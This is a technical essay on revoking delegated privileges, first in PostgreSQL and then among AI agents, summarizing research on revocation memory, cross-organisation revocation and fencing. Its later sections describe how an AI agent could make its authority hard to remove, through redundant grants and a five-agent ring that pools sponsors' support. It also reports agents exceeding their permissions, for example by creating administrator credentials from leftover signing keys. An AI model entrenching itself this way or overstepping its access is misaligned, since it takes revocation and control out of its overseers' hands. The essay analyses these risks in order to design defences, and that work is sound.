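PostgreSQL had adopted neither patch by 23 November 2026, and both functions in its source code still used *aclmask*. At the start of August, Champion's patch had moved from the July round of reviews to the September round. Tiwari and later Reshke thought it was right, but it still needed review, and no developer with the authority to adopt it had taken it on.

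### Tracing circles instead of forbidding them

With both patches, A and B could still form a circle of grants when each had a grant from O, because the patches change only how PostgreSQL treats membership. Haas had suggested a more general solution in 2024, during an argument about role grants.

The argument began with a complaint from Dominique Devienne, whose organisation's security model stopped working in PostgreSQL 16. In that version, a role that creates another role automatically becomes a member of it. Devienne's model also required some of the new roles to be members of the role that created them, and PostgreSQL refused this as circular. Devienne proposed that PostgreSQL should ignore memberships that give only the right to administer a role when it checks for circles.

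Haas (2024), in *Backward compat issue with v16 around ROLEs*, replied that he had made the change and that it was too late to alter version 16. He also thought the old arrangement had never been secure. In earlier versions, anyone allowed to create roles could give themselves permission to run programs and write files on the server, and then easily become a superuser.

He used the circular graph to defend the ban on circular grants, with a boss, Alice and Bob in place of O, A and B. PostgreSQL 16 applied the same principle to role membership, so that two administrators couldn't keep control of each other's roles after the person who originally gave them that control was gone.

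But Haas also thought the ban might be unnecessary. He asked why the code couldn't work out that Alice's only remaining source was the circle, and then delete the grants she and Bob made to each other. The existing test, whether Alice has more than zero sources, "only works if there are no cycles". In effect, he proposed replacing the count with a reachability test.

Johnston was "definitely not keen" on dealing with circles in the graph. He accepted that version 16 had broken a working system, but didn't see why anyone designing from scratch would want to support that model. He thought a user should be able to delegate abilities to a role they create, but the new role should not be able to act as its creator. He preferred to keep the roles that own objects and create other roles separate from the roles that applications use.

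Haas and Johnston were partly discussing different circles. In the case of Alice and Bob, two grantors gave each other the same privilege. In Devienne's case, two roles would be members of each other, so each could potentially use everything the other had. Haas had noticed this ambiguity while working on the 2022 change, and it made him less willing to use "circular" in an error message. Tracing grants back to the owner shows what should happen to Alice and Bob after a revocation, but not whether a role should be able to act as its creator, so Johnston's objection to that would still apply.

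Concurrency was one of three practical difficulties with tracing that Haas named. Suppose A has a grant from M, B has one from N, and A and B have granted the privilege to each other. If M and N revoke at once, each search may still find the grant that the other is removing, and both may leave the circle in place. The system would have to process the two revocations one after the other, or search again after both had finished.

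He also wondered whether pg_dump could handle circular grants. For a restore to work, each grantor must already have the grant option before the restore repeats their grants. The restore can ensure this by searching from the owner and repeating the owner's grants first, then each person's in the order the search reached them. This works for any circle that the owner still supports, as long as the restore doesn't also ban circles.

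The third difficulty was that PostgreSQL has separate code for role grants and for grants on other objects. Haas had worked hard to make the two behave alike and didn't want to change only one. Changing both takes more work, but that isn't an argument against tracing.

Johnston's preference for forbidding circles makes sense if few people need them, since a graph without circles is easier to understand. But a ban protects the owner only if no circle has got past it, and PostgreSQL's check has let several kinds through. Tracing grants at revocation would remove those circles however they arose, as long as the trace ignored authority gained through role membership.

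Tracing would also largely answer Tiwari's objection. PostgreSQL could accept an old self-grant when restoring a database, because the self-grant would no longer let its maker keep the privilege after the owner revoked it.

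## What must be recorded when AI agents have several delegators

A system can trace grants back to the owner only if it has recorded them. A database stores an entry for each grant command. AI agents hand work to one another while a task is running, sometimes across several companies' systems, and often pass on permissions with the work. Researchers who study agents usually call this delegation, and call the grantor a delegator or a parent.

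### How an agent comes to have several delegators

Suppose a company has one agent that coordinates travel bookings and another that coordinates invoices. Both need customer records, so both delegate the lookup to the same specialist agent. The specialist now has the same permission from two sources, as C does in the two-grantors graph, although nobody was trying to make its authority hard to remove. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes similar cases, such as a task agent that gets its authority from both a scheduling agent and a billing agent.

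They looked for this kind of sharing by running workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building applications out of several agents. In 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input they ran, some agent had more than one delegator, and in 8, agents run by different organisations shared such an agent. Because they designed the workflows themselves, these proportions are weak evidence of how common sharing is in ordinary use.

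They also extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 LangGraph applications written by other people. Of these graphs, 31 had at least one point with several parents, and 29 contained cycles. The graphs show which step of a program can follow which, so a cycle may only mean that an agent can send work back for another attempt. But if every handoff also passes on a permission, the cycle creates circular grants.

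### Same access today, different answers after a revocation

Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, study what a system has to remember about such grants. In one of their examples, an organisation, O, lets a manager agent, A, post messages in a channel, and A passes this permission on to another agent, B. B then receives a second grant, which comes from O in one history and from A in the other:

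- First history: O→A, A→B, O→B
- Second history: O→A, A→B, A→B again

At this point, A and B can both post in either history, and chains of grants connect the same pairs. Then O revokes its grant to A, and B tries to post a message. The system should allow this in the first history and refuse it in the second. If it has stored only who has the permission, or only who can reach whom through chains of grants, it has the same information in both cases and must get one of them wrong.

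Griffiths and Wade had already found that a list of holders was not enough. Choi and colleagues prove that a complete table of who can reach whom isn't enough either, and count the distinctions it misses. They treat two histories as equivalent if every possible future sequence of grants, revocations and uses is valid after both or after neither. A system doesn't need to record the differences between equivalent histories, but if it omits any other difference, it will wrongly accept or reject some possible future sequence.

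Their model uses the reachability rule. A single permission lets its holder both use the object and pass the permission on. Revoking a grant that doesn't exist has no effect.

The proof is easiest to follow with three holders besides O, connected by the chain O→A→B→C. The shortcut grants O→B, O→C and A→C, which skip past parts of the chain, may each be present or absent, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 graphs. All eight have the same reachability, because the chain already connects every pair that a shortcut could connect.

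Yet a suitable revocation can reveal whether any given shortcut is there:

| Shortcut to test | Grants to revoke first | Then check |
|---|---|---|
| O→B | A→B | Can B use the permission? |
| O→C | A→C, B→C | Can C use the permission? |
| A→C | O→C, B→C | Can C use the permission? |

In the last row, A→C is the only grant to C that could remain, and A still has the permission from O. So C can use the permission exactly when A→C was present at the start. Any two of the eight graphs differ in at least one shortcut, and the test for that shortcut gives opposite answers on them. A system that always answers correctly must therefore distinguish all eight graphs, which takes three bits of memory.

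With *N* holders besides O, there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible shortcuts, so at least 2^(*N*(*N* − 1)/2) histories share the same reachability but need different treatment later. For ten holders, that is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion histories.

Having each agent carry proof of its own chain doesn't solve the problem. Suppose O has granted a permission to A, B and C, and C may or may not have also granted it to B. Either way, A's only chain is O→A. O then revokes its grants to A and B, and B tries to grant the permission to A. B can do this only if C had granted it the permission, so A's future access depends on a grant that wasn't in A's chain.

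### How much memory this takes

Choi and colleagues also calculate how many bits a system needs for *N* holders, with or without revocation. The last column gives figures for 100 holders and one permission. A system with *r* permissions that don't affect one another needs *r* times as many bits.

| Rules | Memory grows with | 100 holders |
|---|---|---|
| No revocation | *N* | 100 bits |
| Revocation, any number of grantors | *N*² | About 10,000 bits |
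| Revocation, one grantor per holder | *N* log *N* | About 660 bits |

Without revocation, nobody ever loses the permission, so the system needs only one bit per holder to record who has it. With revocation, the system must also record who granted it. Each holder could have a grant from O or from any of the other *N* − 1 holders, so there are *N*² possible grants, and recording which of them exist takes *N*² bits. Deleting unsupported grants hardly lowers this figure, because in almost all of the possible graphs every holder has a chain from O. If each holder can have only one grantor, the system needs only about log₂ *N* bits per holder to record which one.

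These amounts are small. Ten thousand bits is 1.25 kilobytes, and a plain list of 50,000 grants among 10,000 holders would fit in 200 kilobytes. Saving storage space is therefore a poor reason for a database or a permission server to discard the history of grants.

The requirement is harder to meet when a language model has to keep the record in a short written summary. Choi and colleagues give a lower limit on the resulting error rate, assuming each shortcut is equally likely to be present or absent. A summary that retains half the information about the shortcuts leads to wrong answers on at least 11% of randomly chosen tests, and one that retains nine tenths does so on at least about 1.3%. Going back to the original history can reduce errors below these limits, but thinking for longer about the same summary can't, because it adds no information about the grants.

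### Limiting each agent to one delegator

A system could avoid most of this by refusing any grant to an agent that already has one. This would save memory and prevent circular grants. In the circular graph, B's grant back to A would fail because A already has O's grant. Longer circles would fail for the same reason. If the members of a circle have any authority, at least one of them must have a grant from outside, and that member would need a second grant from inside to complete the circle.

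A limit of two grantors would not have this effect, because if O grants a permission to both A and B, and they grant it to each other, each has exactly two grantors.

The one-grantor limit gives up a backup source of authority. In an example from Choi and colleagues, the grants are O→A, O→B and A→B, and B keeps its access if either O or A revokes its grant to B. Under the limit, B can have only one of the two grants to it, and loses access when that grant is revoked.

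The first coordinator to delegate therefore becomes the shared specialist's only source of authority. If the travel project ends and its coordinator revokes the permission, the specialist stops working on invoices too. A planned handover has the same problem, because the new grantor can't delegate the permission until the old one has revoked it.

Choi and colleagues consider one version of the limit that rejects the second grant and another that accepts the command but does nothing. Rejecting it seems much better, because otherwise the invoice coordinator is not told that its grant was never recorded. Developers could also run a separate copy of the specialist for each coordinator. Each copy would then have one delegator, and revoking one copy's permission would not affect the other.

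### When a language model keeps the record

Choi and colleagues then tested how well language models handle these decisions. The main test cases come in pairs like the two histories above, with the same permissions and reachability, followed by the same revocation and request. The correct answer is to allow the request in one case and deny it in the other. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly, so a model that always allows requests scores zero, and random guessing averages a quarter.

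In the first experiment, four openly available models each answered 16 pairs. They received an automatic extract of the events, limited to 256 tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). In some runs they could also use a permission check, which returned either the correct decision from a trusted record or a sham answer unrelated to the grants.

| Correct pairs out of 16 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 | Ministral 3 | Mistral Small 4 |
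|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Extract and sham check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extract and correct check | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |

The bottom row is less impressive than it looks because those models only had to follow an answer they had been given. It does rule out misunderstanding the task or being unable to format a reply as reasons they failed with the extract.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had to work out the answers itself. With the full history it got 30 of 32 pairs right, and both mistakes were refusals of permitted requests. With a 256-token extract it got none right, because the two extracts in every pair were identical and had lost the information needed to tell the cases apart. This score therefore doesn't measure how well GPT-5.6 reasons.

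Models can still answer incorrectly when they have the full history. In a separate test, the four open models were given every event but had to answer immediately, and each got between 0 and 3 of 128 pairs right. In another test, they received a more structured history and could analyse it before answering. Qwen and Gemma solved all 32 pairs, Ministral 30 and Mistral Small 10. The two tests used different cases and formats, so the chance to analyse first may explain only part of the difference.

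An agent that runs for a long time may have to rely on notes instead of its full history. To test this, Choi and colleagues had Qwen and Gemma read 64 events in batches of eight. After each batch, the model rewrote its memory without knowing which revocation would come at the end. The memory could hold 1,024 tokens, and a complete and correct record never needed more than 833.

| Correct pairs out of 96 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
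|---|---|---|
| Using the model's own memory | 57 | 61 |
| Using the full history | 90 | 86 |
| Using a correct record | 94 | 88 |

The researchers also used a program to check whether each saved memory contained enough information to answer questions about four possible revocations. This let them distinguish errors caused by inadequate memories from errors the model made despite having adequate ones. Where earlier grants had expired, Gemma's memories passed the program's checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

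Cascading revocations caused the opposite problem. None of Gemma's 32 pairs of memories was valid. One error was keeping a grant after dropping the one it depended on. When the program discarded the records it couldn't use, the remaining ones gave correct answers in 31 of the 32 pairs. Automatically removing unsupported grants would therefore have fixed most of these memories.

Memory size also mattered. In a test with four permissions, Qwen's notes supported the right answers in none of 32 pairs with a limit of 128 tokens, and in all 32 with a limit of 1,024. At 256 tokens, going from one permission to eight cut Qwen's score from 32 to 4.

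A longer test with twelve rounds of updates used a stricter standard. Every retained grant had to be still in force, and the notes could not contain formatting errors. At 1,024 tokens, Gemma met this standard in 1 of 128 pairs, and the other three models met it in none. These results exaggerate how much information the models lost, since Gemma's notes supported the right answers in 64 pairs once the program ignored records it couldn't read or use.

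Keeping the record outside the model is safer, but the model may still not consult it. With reasoning on, Qwen used the permission check in 24 of 64 cases and got all 24 right. It answered the other 40 from the extract, and solved 12 of 32 pairs overall. With reasoning off, it solved all 32 pairs. In a later test with a simpler procedure, it used the check in 58 of 64 cases with reasoning on.

A hard gate is a program that removes this choice by comparing every proposed action with a trusted record and blocking any the record doesn't support. Without a gate, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in 128 cases, and all eight took effect. In a separate run of 128 cases with the gate, it again attempted eight, and none took effect. The gate didn't improve Qwen's judgement. Qwen solved no pairs in either run, and a gate can't help when a model wrongly declines an action it is allowed to take.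 The gate also has to keep the history of grants, which the model would otherwise have to remember.

All these cases are synthetic, and the main ones repeat one small pattern of grants that contains no circles. The experiments cover only five models. The researchers also assume that the system correctly identifies everyone who grants or revokes, which an attacker might try to prevent. The questions seem to have been clear, though. Two people independently reviewed a sample of 58 cases, a third settled their disagreements, and the final judgements matched the intended answers on all 142 decisions.

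### Revoking one delegation across organisations

A single trusted gate that holds the whole record can search it from the owner after each revocation. Liu and colleagues consider what to do when several organisations run the agents and none has a complete, central record.

Two simple methods give wrong results. When A revokes its grant to C, a full cascade removes C and everyone below it, even if C still has a grant from B, as in the two-grantors graph. A cascade limited to agents in A's organisation can remove too few. If A is C's only delegator and C has delegated to D in another organisation, this cascade removes C but not D.

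VERA names the individual grant to revoke. Write *G* for the graph, *e* for the revoked grant, and reach(*G*) for the agents that have a chain from an owner. The agents that lose authority are:

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

The backslash means "without", so these are the agents that had a chain before the revocation and have none afterwards. Equivalently, an agent loses its authority exactly when every chain to it used *e*.

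If A and B revoke their grants to C at the same time, neither revocation alone removes anybody, because the other grant is still in the old graph. A system that computes the two results separately from that graph and then combines them will leave C in place with no remaining grant. Haas worried about the same problem in PostgreSQL. Liu and colleagues tried this method on 39,991 sets of two to four revocations on random graphs, and it missed someone in about 21% of them. Deleting all the revoked grants before searching fixes the problem.

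An organisation that receives a revocation may not have the whole graph, so VERA sends evidence with it. The evidence divides the agents into a set *T* that loses authority and a set *W* that keeps it. The recipient accepts the division if:

1. Every agent in *W* has a signed chain from an owner that contains no revoked grant.
2. No owner is in *T*, and every agent in *T* has a signed, complete list of the grants it has accepted. Any of those grants still in force come from other agents in *T*.
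3. *T* and *W* don't overlap, and together they match a signed list of everyone who had authority before.

Liu and colleagues prove that *T* is then exactly the right set. Any chain from an owner to someone in *T* would have to include a grant from someone outside *T* to someone in it, which the second condition rules out.

This guarantee covers only the revocations that the recipient has received, so a delayed message can leave an agent with authority it should have lost. It also depends on organisations not signing false or contradictory lists, and on one surviving chain always being enough, which is not true for an action that needs two approvals.

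For the main test, Liu and colleagues ran their 25 LangGraph combinations 20 times each and replayed the resulting delegations. In the 320 revocations where the agent had another delegator, VERA always preserved the agent's authority and the full cascade always removed it. Across 1,960 revocations, the full cascade gave the right result in 35.7% and the cascade within one organisation in 49.0%. VERA was bound to be right in all of them because its own formula defined the right result.

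The attacks are a better test of the software. It rejected all 500 revocations signed by someone without the right to make them and all 260 attempts to leave a grant out of the evidence. The software is also fast enough for occasional revocations. With 2,000 agents, finding who loses authority took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took just under half a second.

### Work that is already under way

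Revoking an agent's authority doesn't necessarily stop actions it has already started, such as queuing a message, scheduling a job or reserving something with an outside service. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a revocation during a long task must interrupt the agents involved, and that checking permissions only at the start is not enough. System R checked permissions once per transaction, which is harder to justify when an agent's task can continue long after the process that started it has ended.

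Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a way to establish that withdrawn authority can't cause anything further. They allow several independent sources of authority, called roots, each of which plays the part of O. For every piece of work, the system records the smallest sets of roots that would be enough to authorise it, and which of those sets the work is currently using. With two roots, O₁ and O₂, work that began under O₁ could have any of these records:

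| Sufficient sets | Meaning | If O₁ withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| {O₁} | Only O₁ authorises it | The work must end |
| {O₁}, {O₂} | Either root is enough | It can switch to O₂ |
| {O₁, O₂} | Both roots are needed | The work must end |

Before the switch in the middle row can happen, the system must make a new decision under O₂'s current authority, for the same remaining operation and with no wider effects, and record the change in one indivisible step. Otherwise an agent shared by O₁ and O₂ could continue O₁'s job on authority that O₁ has withdrawn, just because O₂ still trusts the agent with something. Zhu and Wang call this laundering a root's authority.

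When O₁ withdraws, the protocol works as follows:

1. A central ledger retires O₁'s current authority, so nobody can use it to issue or extend permissions.
2. Each service on which the agents can act sets up a fence, which rejects any later action that relies on the retired authority.
3. Each service accounts for the actions it accepted before its fence was up, and for messages still travelling between services.
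4. A verifier issues a certificate if everything is accounted for. If it finds work still open it reports that, and if evidence is missing it reports that the result is indeterminate.

Zhu and Wang prove that once a certificate exists, no registered service will accept further actions under the retired authority. Work that has properly switched to O₂ can continue. The certificate doesn't undo anything a service accepted before its fence was in place.

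The proof requires the records to list every sufficient set of roots, every service the agents can reach to be registered, and every protected action to pass through a fence. If one service offers no way to inspect or block its pending work, the result stays indeterminate. This is safe, but an organisation that depends on such a service might never get a certificate.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases, all on a local system with simulated services. In both cases that tested it, cancelling a task didn't stop an action the task had already scheduled. Retiring the authority without a fence didn't stop the action either. With a fence, the service rejected the action in all four cases, including one where the system restarted and one where a process was working from old information. All 17 cases ended as expected, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 deliberately altered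 records. Only one case involved switching to another root, so there is little practical evidence yet for the part of the protocol that protects shared agents.

### Circular grants in these designs

Suppose O revokes its grant to A in the circular graph, where A and B have granted the permission to each other.

In Choi and colleagues' model, A and B both lose the permission, as the reachability rule requires. One version of the model deletes their grants. The other keeps them on record without effect, so if O later grants the permission to A again, A's old grant to B becomes active too. Deleting the grants seems safer, since O may have forgotten about B by then.

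The software for their experiments instead ties each grant permanently to one earlier grant that supports it. A circle can't support itself this way, for the same reason as under the grant-order rule. But removing the supporting grant also removes the later one, even if the later grant's grantor has the permission from someone else. The effect is much like that of Griffiths and Wade's labelled grants, except that the software chooses the label.

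VERA's definition doesn't allow circles. When agents hand work back and forth, Liu and colleagues treat each handoff as a separate event, so the circle becomes a chain from O to A's first run, then to B, then to A's second run. Revoking O's grant removes all of them.

Unrolling can also take the permission away from someone who would otherwise keep it, as the grant-order rule did when B granted it to A after A had granted it to C. If A granted the permission to C during A's first run, C's permission depends on that run alone. C then loses the permission when O revokes its grant to A, even if O has also granted it to B.

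The ban on circles seems unnecessary for working out who loses authority. VERA's formula gives the right answer on the circular graph, since neither A nor B is reachable after O revokes. The evidence would also pass the recipient's checks, because A's only remaining grant comes from B, B's only grant comes from A, and both are in *T*. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, and left the 29 graphs with cycles out of their replay.

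In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a circular grant adds nothing to the record. A and B both depend on the set {O}, and B's grant to A only supplies {O} again. When O's authority is retired, neither A nor B has a sufficient set left, whereas under the counting rule each could still cite the other's grant.

This protection is weaker when someone in the middle of a chain revokes a grant. Suppose O grants the permission to M, M grants it to A, and A and B grant it to each other. M then revokes its grant to A while O's authority remains current. The set {O} still looks valid for both A and B. Zhu and Wang also require the grants that connect a root to the work to remain valid, but a program that checked those grants one at a time would find A→B and B→A both in force. To detect the circle, it would have to check that the grants still form a chain from O.

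## How an AI agent could make its authority hard to remove

Agents that hand work back and forth can create circular grants by accident. An agent could also collect extra grants on purpose, so that it keeps its authority after someone tries to revoke it. How much this helps the agent depends on who may revoke grants, which rule decides whether a grant survives a revocation, and how many others would lose access along with the agent.

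### Measuring how hard a holder is to remove

The first case is an administrator who may delete any grant, whoever made it. Under the reachability rule, we can measure how entrenched a holder is by the smallest number of grants the administrator must delete to break every chain from O to that holder.

This number also equals the largest number of chains that can run from O to the holder without any two sharing a grant. Deleting one grant breaks at most one of these chains, so the administrator must delete at least as many grants as there are chains. Menger's theorem, a 1927 result in graph theory, shows that this many deletions are also enough if the administrator chooses the right grants.

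Most users can revoke only their own grants, and some won't want to revoke them, so the measure has to count only grants made by people who are willing to revoke them. Every chain begins with a grant from O, so O can always remove a holder, but may have to cut off many other people to do it.

Collateral loss is the number of people other than the intended holder who lose the privilege. Liu and colleagues use a similar measure, over-revocation, which is the number of agents that a revocation method wrongly removes.

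In both graphs below, the aim is to remove C:

| Graph | Who revokes | Grants removed | Who else loses the privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two grantors | A and B | A→C, B→C | Nobody |
| Two grantors | O | O→A, O→B | A and B |
| Shared source | A and B | A→C, B→C | Nobody |
| Shared source | O | O→M | M, A and B |

C has two grantors in each graph. To remove C's authority, an administrator must delete two grants in the two-grantors graph but only one in the shared-source graph, where every chain uses O's grant to M. Deleting that grant is also the most harmful option in the table. If O needs the work that M, A and B do, O would rather have two other grants deleted instead.

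An agent could exploit this by becoming the only grantor of other agents that O needs. In a case study by Liu and colleagues, a service account has two grantors and passes its authority on to workers. Neither grantor alone can remove the account, and when both revoke, the workers lose their authority too.

The collateral loss also depends on how the system revokes authority. When Liu and colleagues tested a full cascade on randomly generated graphs, it wrongly removed about 6 agents on average in the smallest graphs and about 80 in the largest. A non-cascading revocation leaves the agents further down in place, so the agent in the middle gains nothing from having others depend on it.

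### Redundant grants, circles and self-grants

An agent with one grant from O could try to protect itself by getting a second grant from an independent grantor, by having an agent it authorised grant the privilege back, or by granting the privilege to itself. The table gives the result when O then revokes:

| Extra grant | Counting | Reachability | Grant order |
|---|---|---|---|
| From an independent grantor | Agent keeps the privilege | Keeps it | Keeps it |
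| Back from an agent it authorised | Keeps it | Loses it | Loses it |
| From itself | Keeps it | Loses it | Loses it, if support must be strictly older |

Getting a grant from an independent grantor works under all three rules because they are all meant to preserve such grants. But the agent has to get someone with separate authority to agree. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a guide for policymakers, warns that highly capable AI systems might manipulate poorly informed users into giving them more permissions.

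The agent could create circular grants and self-grants without persuading anyone with separate authority, but these would protect it only if the system counts grantors or has some other fault. Making copies of itself wouldn't help under the reachability rule either, because the copies would get all their authority from the agent and lose it when the agent did.

Other agents with grantors of their own are much more useful to it.

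### How a ring pools its members' support

Suppose O grants the privilege to five sponsors, S₁ to S₅, and each sponsor grants it to a different agent, A₁ to A₅. Every grant carries the grant option. Any sponsor can remove its own agent's privilege with one revocation.

The agents then make five grants in a ring: A₁→A₂, A₂→A₃, A₃→A₄, A₄→A₅ and A₅→A₁.

If S₁ revokes its grant to A₁, A₁ keeps the privilege through the chain O→S₂→A₂→A₃→A₄→A₅→A₁. If S₂ revokes as well, A₁ and A₂ both still have chains through S₃. Even after four sponsors have revoked, all five agents keep the privilege through the fifth sponsor's grant, and they all lose it at once when that sponsor revokes.

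| | Before the ring | After the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors who must revoke to remove A₁ | 1 | 5 |
| Other agents who then lose the privilege | 0 | 4 |
| Deletions an administrator needs to remove A₁ | 1 | 2 |
| Sponsors who must revoke to remove all five agents | 5 | 5 |

The reachability rule works correctly throughout. Every agent that keeps the privilege has a real chain of grants from O, and the ring never supports itself. But S₅ may become the only source of A₁'s authority without having heard of A₁, while S₁ has revoked the only grant it made and sees no change.

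The ring prevents the sponsors from removing one agent and leaving the rest, but as the last row shows, it doesn't make the whole group harder to remove.

An administrator can still do that by deleting S₁→A₁ and A₅→A₁. This also removes A₁'s grant to A₂, but A₂ keeps the privilege through S₂. Without an administrator, the number of revocations needed depends on whether the agents cooperate. If A₅ agrees to revoke its grant to A₁, only S₁ has to revoke as well. If A₅ refuses but A₄ agrees to revoke its grant to A₅, then S₁, S₅ and A₄ must each revoke a grant.

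Pooling everyone's support takes at least five grants, since each agent needs a grant from another member. The agents could better protect themselves against an administrator if each granted the privilege to all four others. That would take 20 grants, and the administrator would then need five deletions to remove A₁.

The ring protects only the rights that all its members have. If S₁ lets A₁ read and change a table, and the other sponsors let their agents only read it, S₁ alone can still end A₁'s right to change the table. It can't end A₁'s right to read the table alone, because all five sponsors gave their agents that right.

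Limiting the scope of an agent's authority therefore doesn't prevent pooling. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose a limit on an agent's effects, set when a user grants it authority, and a rule that delegation can only narrow that authority. The ring satisfies both conditions because it makes a privilege last longer without broadening it.

### The same ring under the grant-order rule

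Under the counting rule, the sponsors can never remove anyone from the ring, because each agent always keeps one grant from its neighbour. Under the grant-order rule, the result depends on the order in which the agents made their grants.

Suppose the sponsors authorise agents A₁ through A₅ at times 1 through 5. The agents then make the ring's grants at times 6 through 10, starting with A₁→A₂ and ending with A₅→A₁.

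| Agent | Sponsors who can support it | Revocations needed |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | All five | 5 |
| A₂ | S₁, S₂ | 2 |
| A₃ | S₁, S₂, S₃ | 3 |
| A₄ | S₁, S₂, S₃, S₄ | 4 |
| A₅ | All five | 5 |

A₂ is the easiest to remove because A₁ made its grant to A₂ at time 6, when A₁'s only authority came from S₁. A₅'s grant to A₁ at time 10 came too late to support that grant. Some agent is always in this position, whatever order the agents make their grants in, because every other grant in a ring comes too late to support the oldest one.

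Repeating the grants wouldn't help in the original System R, but it would under Fagin's correction. If A₁→A₂, A₂→A₃ and A₃→A₄ are repeated in that order at times 11, 12 and 13, each agent has support from all five sponsors. This takes eight grants in total, compared with five under reachability.

Griffiths and Wade conclude that their procedure revokes privileges that users obtained circularly by colluding. That is true if the circle has lost all its outside support, but the agents in the five-agent ring can keep their authority by colluding as long as at least one sponsor hasn't revoked its grant.

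### Why an agent might do this

The argument that an agent would have a reason to entrench itself doesn't depend on what the agent is trying to achieve:

1. The agent is working towards a goal and will need the privilege for some time.
2. Someone may revoke the privilege before the agent has finished.
3. Extra grants make it less likely that a revocation will succeed, and they cost the agent little.
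4. Nothing in the agent's goals or training weighs strongly enough against getting them.
5. So the agent has a reason to get them.

This is a case of what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would have reason to take some of the same intermediate steps.

The ring can make A₁ much less likely to lose the privilege. If each sponsor has a one in ten chance of revoking in a given month, independently of the others, then without the ring A₁ has a one in ten chance of losing the privilege that month. With the ring, A₁ loses it only if all five sponsors revoke, and the chance of that is one in 100,000. But if all five would revoke for the same reason, such as an order from O, the chance is still one in ten.

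The second premise fails for an agent that finishes its task in a few minutes, since nobody is likely to revoke anything in that time. It's more plausible for agents that run for weeks.

Extra grants may also have more drawbacks than the third premise allows. Once the ring exists, the sponsors can stop A₁ only by stopping everyone in it, so misconduct by A₁ threatens A₂'s access, which it did not do before. An unusual set of grants may also attract attention and lead to the revocation the agent wanted to avoid. And an agent prepared to break rules may have easier options, such as using a stolen password.

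The fourth premise is the most doubtful. An agent that aims to do what O wants has no use for the privilege once O wants it back. But developers often train agents to complete tasks, which is a slightly different aim, and an agent trained that way might treat a lost permission as another obstacle. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger thezvi, describes an internal OpenAI model that the company had trained to keep working for long periods without giving up. The model showed the same persistence when it met the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

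That example also suggests that an agent whose behaviour looks like a search for authority could have ended up with redundant grants just by being persistent, without ever considering whether it might lose its authority.

Ordinary concern for reliability also makes authority hard to remove. An engineer who wants a service to keep running gives it a second grantor in case the first one leaves, and could justify this with the calculation above. Agents that learned from such engineers might form a ring for the same reason, and the grant graph would look the same as if they had meant to resist revocation.

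Other evidence may help to tell the two apart. It would be suspicious if an agent sought extra grants just after learning that someone planned to revoke its privilege, hid them from the owner, or asked for a privilege its task didn't need. But the ring is equally hard to break whatever the agents intended, so it seems better to design defences around the grants than around guesses about motives.

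### What AI systems have done

AI systems have widened their own access in several reported cases. The most serious occurred during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. In a separate test, another model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential.

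That credential is in one respect more worrying than a circular grant, because nobody had granted it. A search of the grant graph wouldn't find it, and revoking the model's recorded grants would leave it in place. Someone would have to cancel the credential itself or replace the signing key to disable it.

According to OpenAI, the models did this because they were trying to complete the tests. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods when their proper tools didn't work. This supports the view that agents will take access they weren't given if it helps with a task, but it is not evidence that the models were trying to survive a revocation.

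*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports a similar but smaller case, in which a model looking for earnings figures used exposed credentials without permission. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* mentions another, in which a model started a coding session inside its own with higher permissions than it needed. OpenAI rated the second failure as low severity.

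Forlini also describes agents that used a shared software repository as a message board, where they posted progress reports and requests for help and acted on one another's notes. A ring would need roughly this kind of coordination, so we can't rule one out by assuming that agents cooperate only when told to.

None of these cases involved circular grants, or agents extending one another's authority through grants, so the evidence that agents would form a ring is indirect. It is the argument about incentives, along with separate examples of agents widening their access and of agents cooperating without permission.

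### Defences and what they cost

The simplest ban stops a holder from granting a privilege back to its grantor. It prevents a circle of two agents but allows the five-agent ring, because A₁ is not A₅'s grantor. Lane's check in PostgreSQL also accepts the ring, because every agent has its own sponsor.

A ban on all circles would block the last grant, from A₅ to A₁. The other four would form a chain from A₁ to A₅. A₁ would then have one sponsor behind it, A₂ two, and so on up to A₅, which would still have all five. An agent could therefore get the ring's full protection by being at the end of the chain. The ban would also prevent two agents from protecting each other, since only one of them could grant the privilege to the other.

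Never giving agents the grant option would prevent pooling completely, but then a coordinating agent couldn't bring in a specialist without asking a person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests a less drastic measure, meta-permissions, which determine which permissions a particular delegator may pass on. An organisation could then let agents share harmless permissions freely while keeping control of dangerous ones.

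Tying each grant to one earlier grant, as Choi and colleagues do in their software, would also help. A₅'s grant to A₁ would then rest only on S₅'s grant to A₅, so S₁ and S₅ could together remove A₁. To pool all their authority, the agents would need 20 grants instead of 5, because each agent would need a separate grant for each of the other four sponsors. But honest grantors would also lose the benefit of a second source.

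Strong revocation doesn't help the sponsors. If S₁ uses it against A₁, A₅'s grant stays, because A₅ has authority from S₅ and so is independent of S₁. It does help O, since nobody is independent of O. Cramer and colleagues define a strong local delete, and O could use it on A₁ as follows:

1. O grants A₁ the privilege directly, so that there is a grant to revoke.
2. O revokes that grant. The system also deletes the grants to A₁ from S₁ and A₅.
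3. A₁ has now lost the right to pass the privilege on, so the system deletes its grant to A₂.
4. The system issues a replacement grant from O to A₂.

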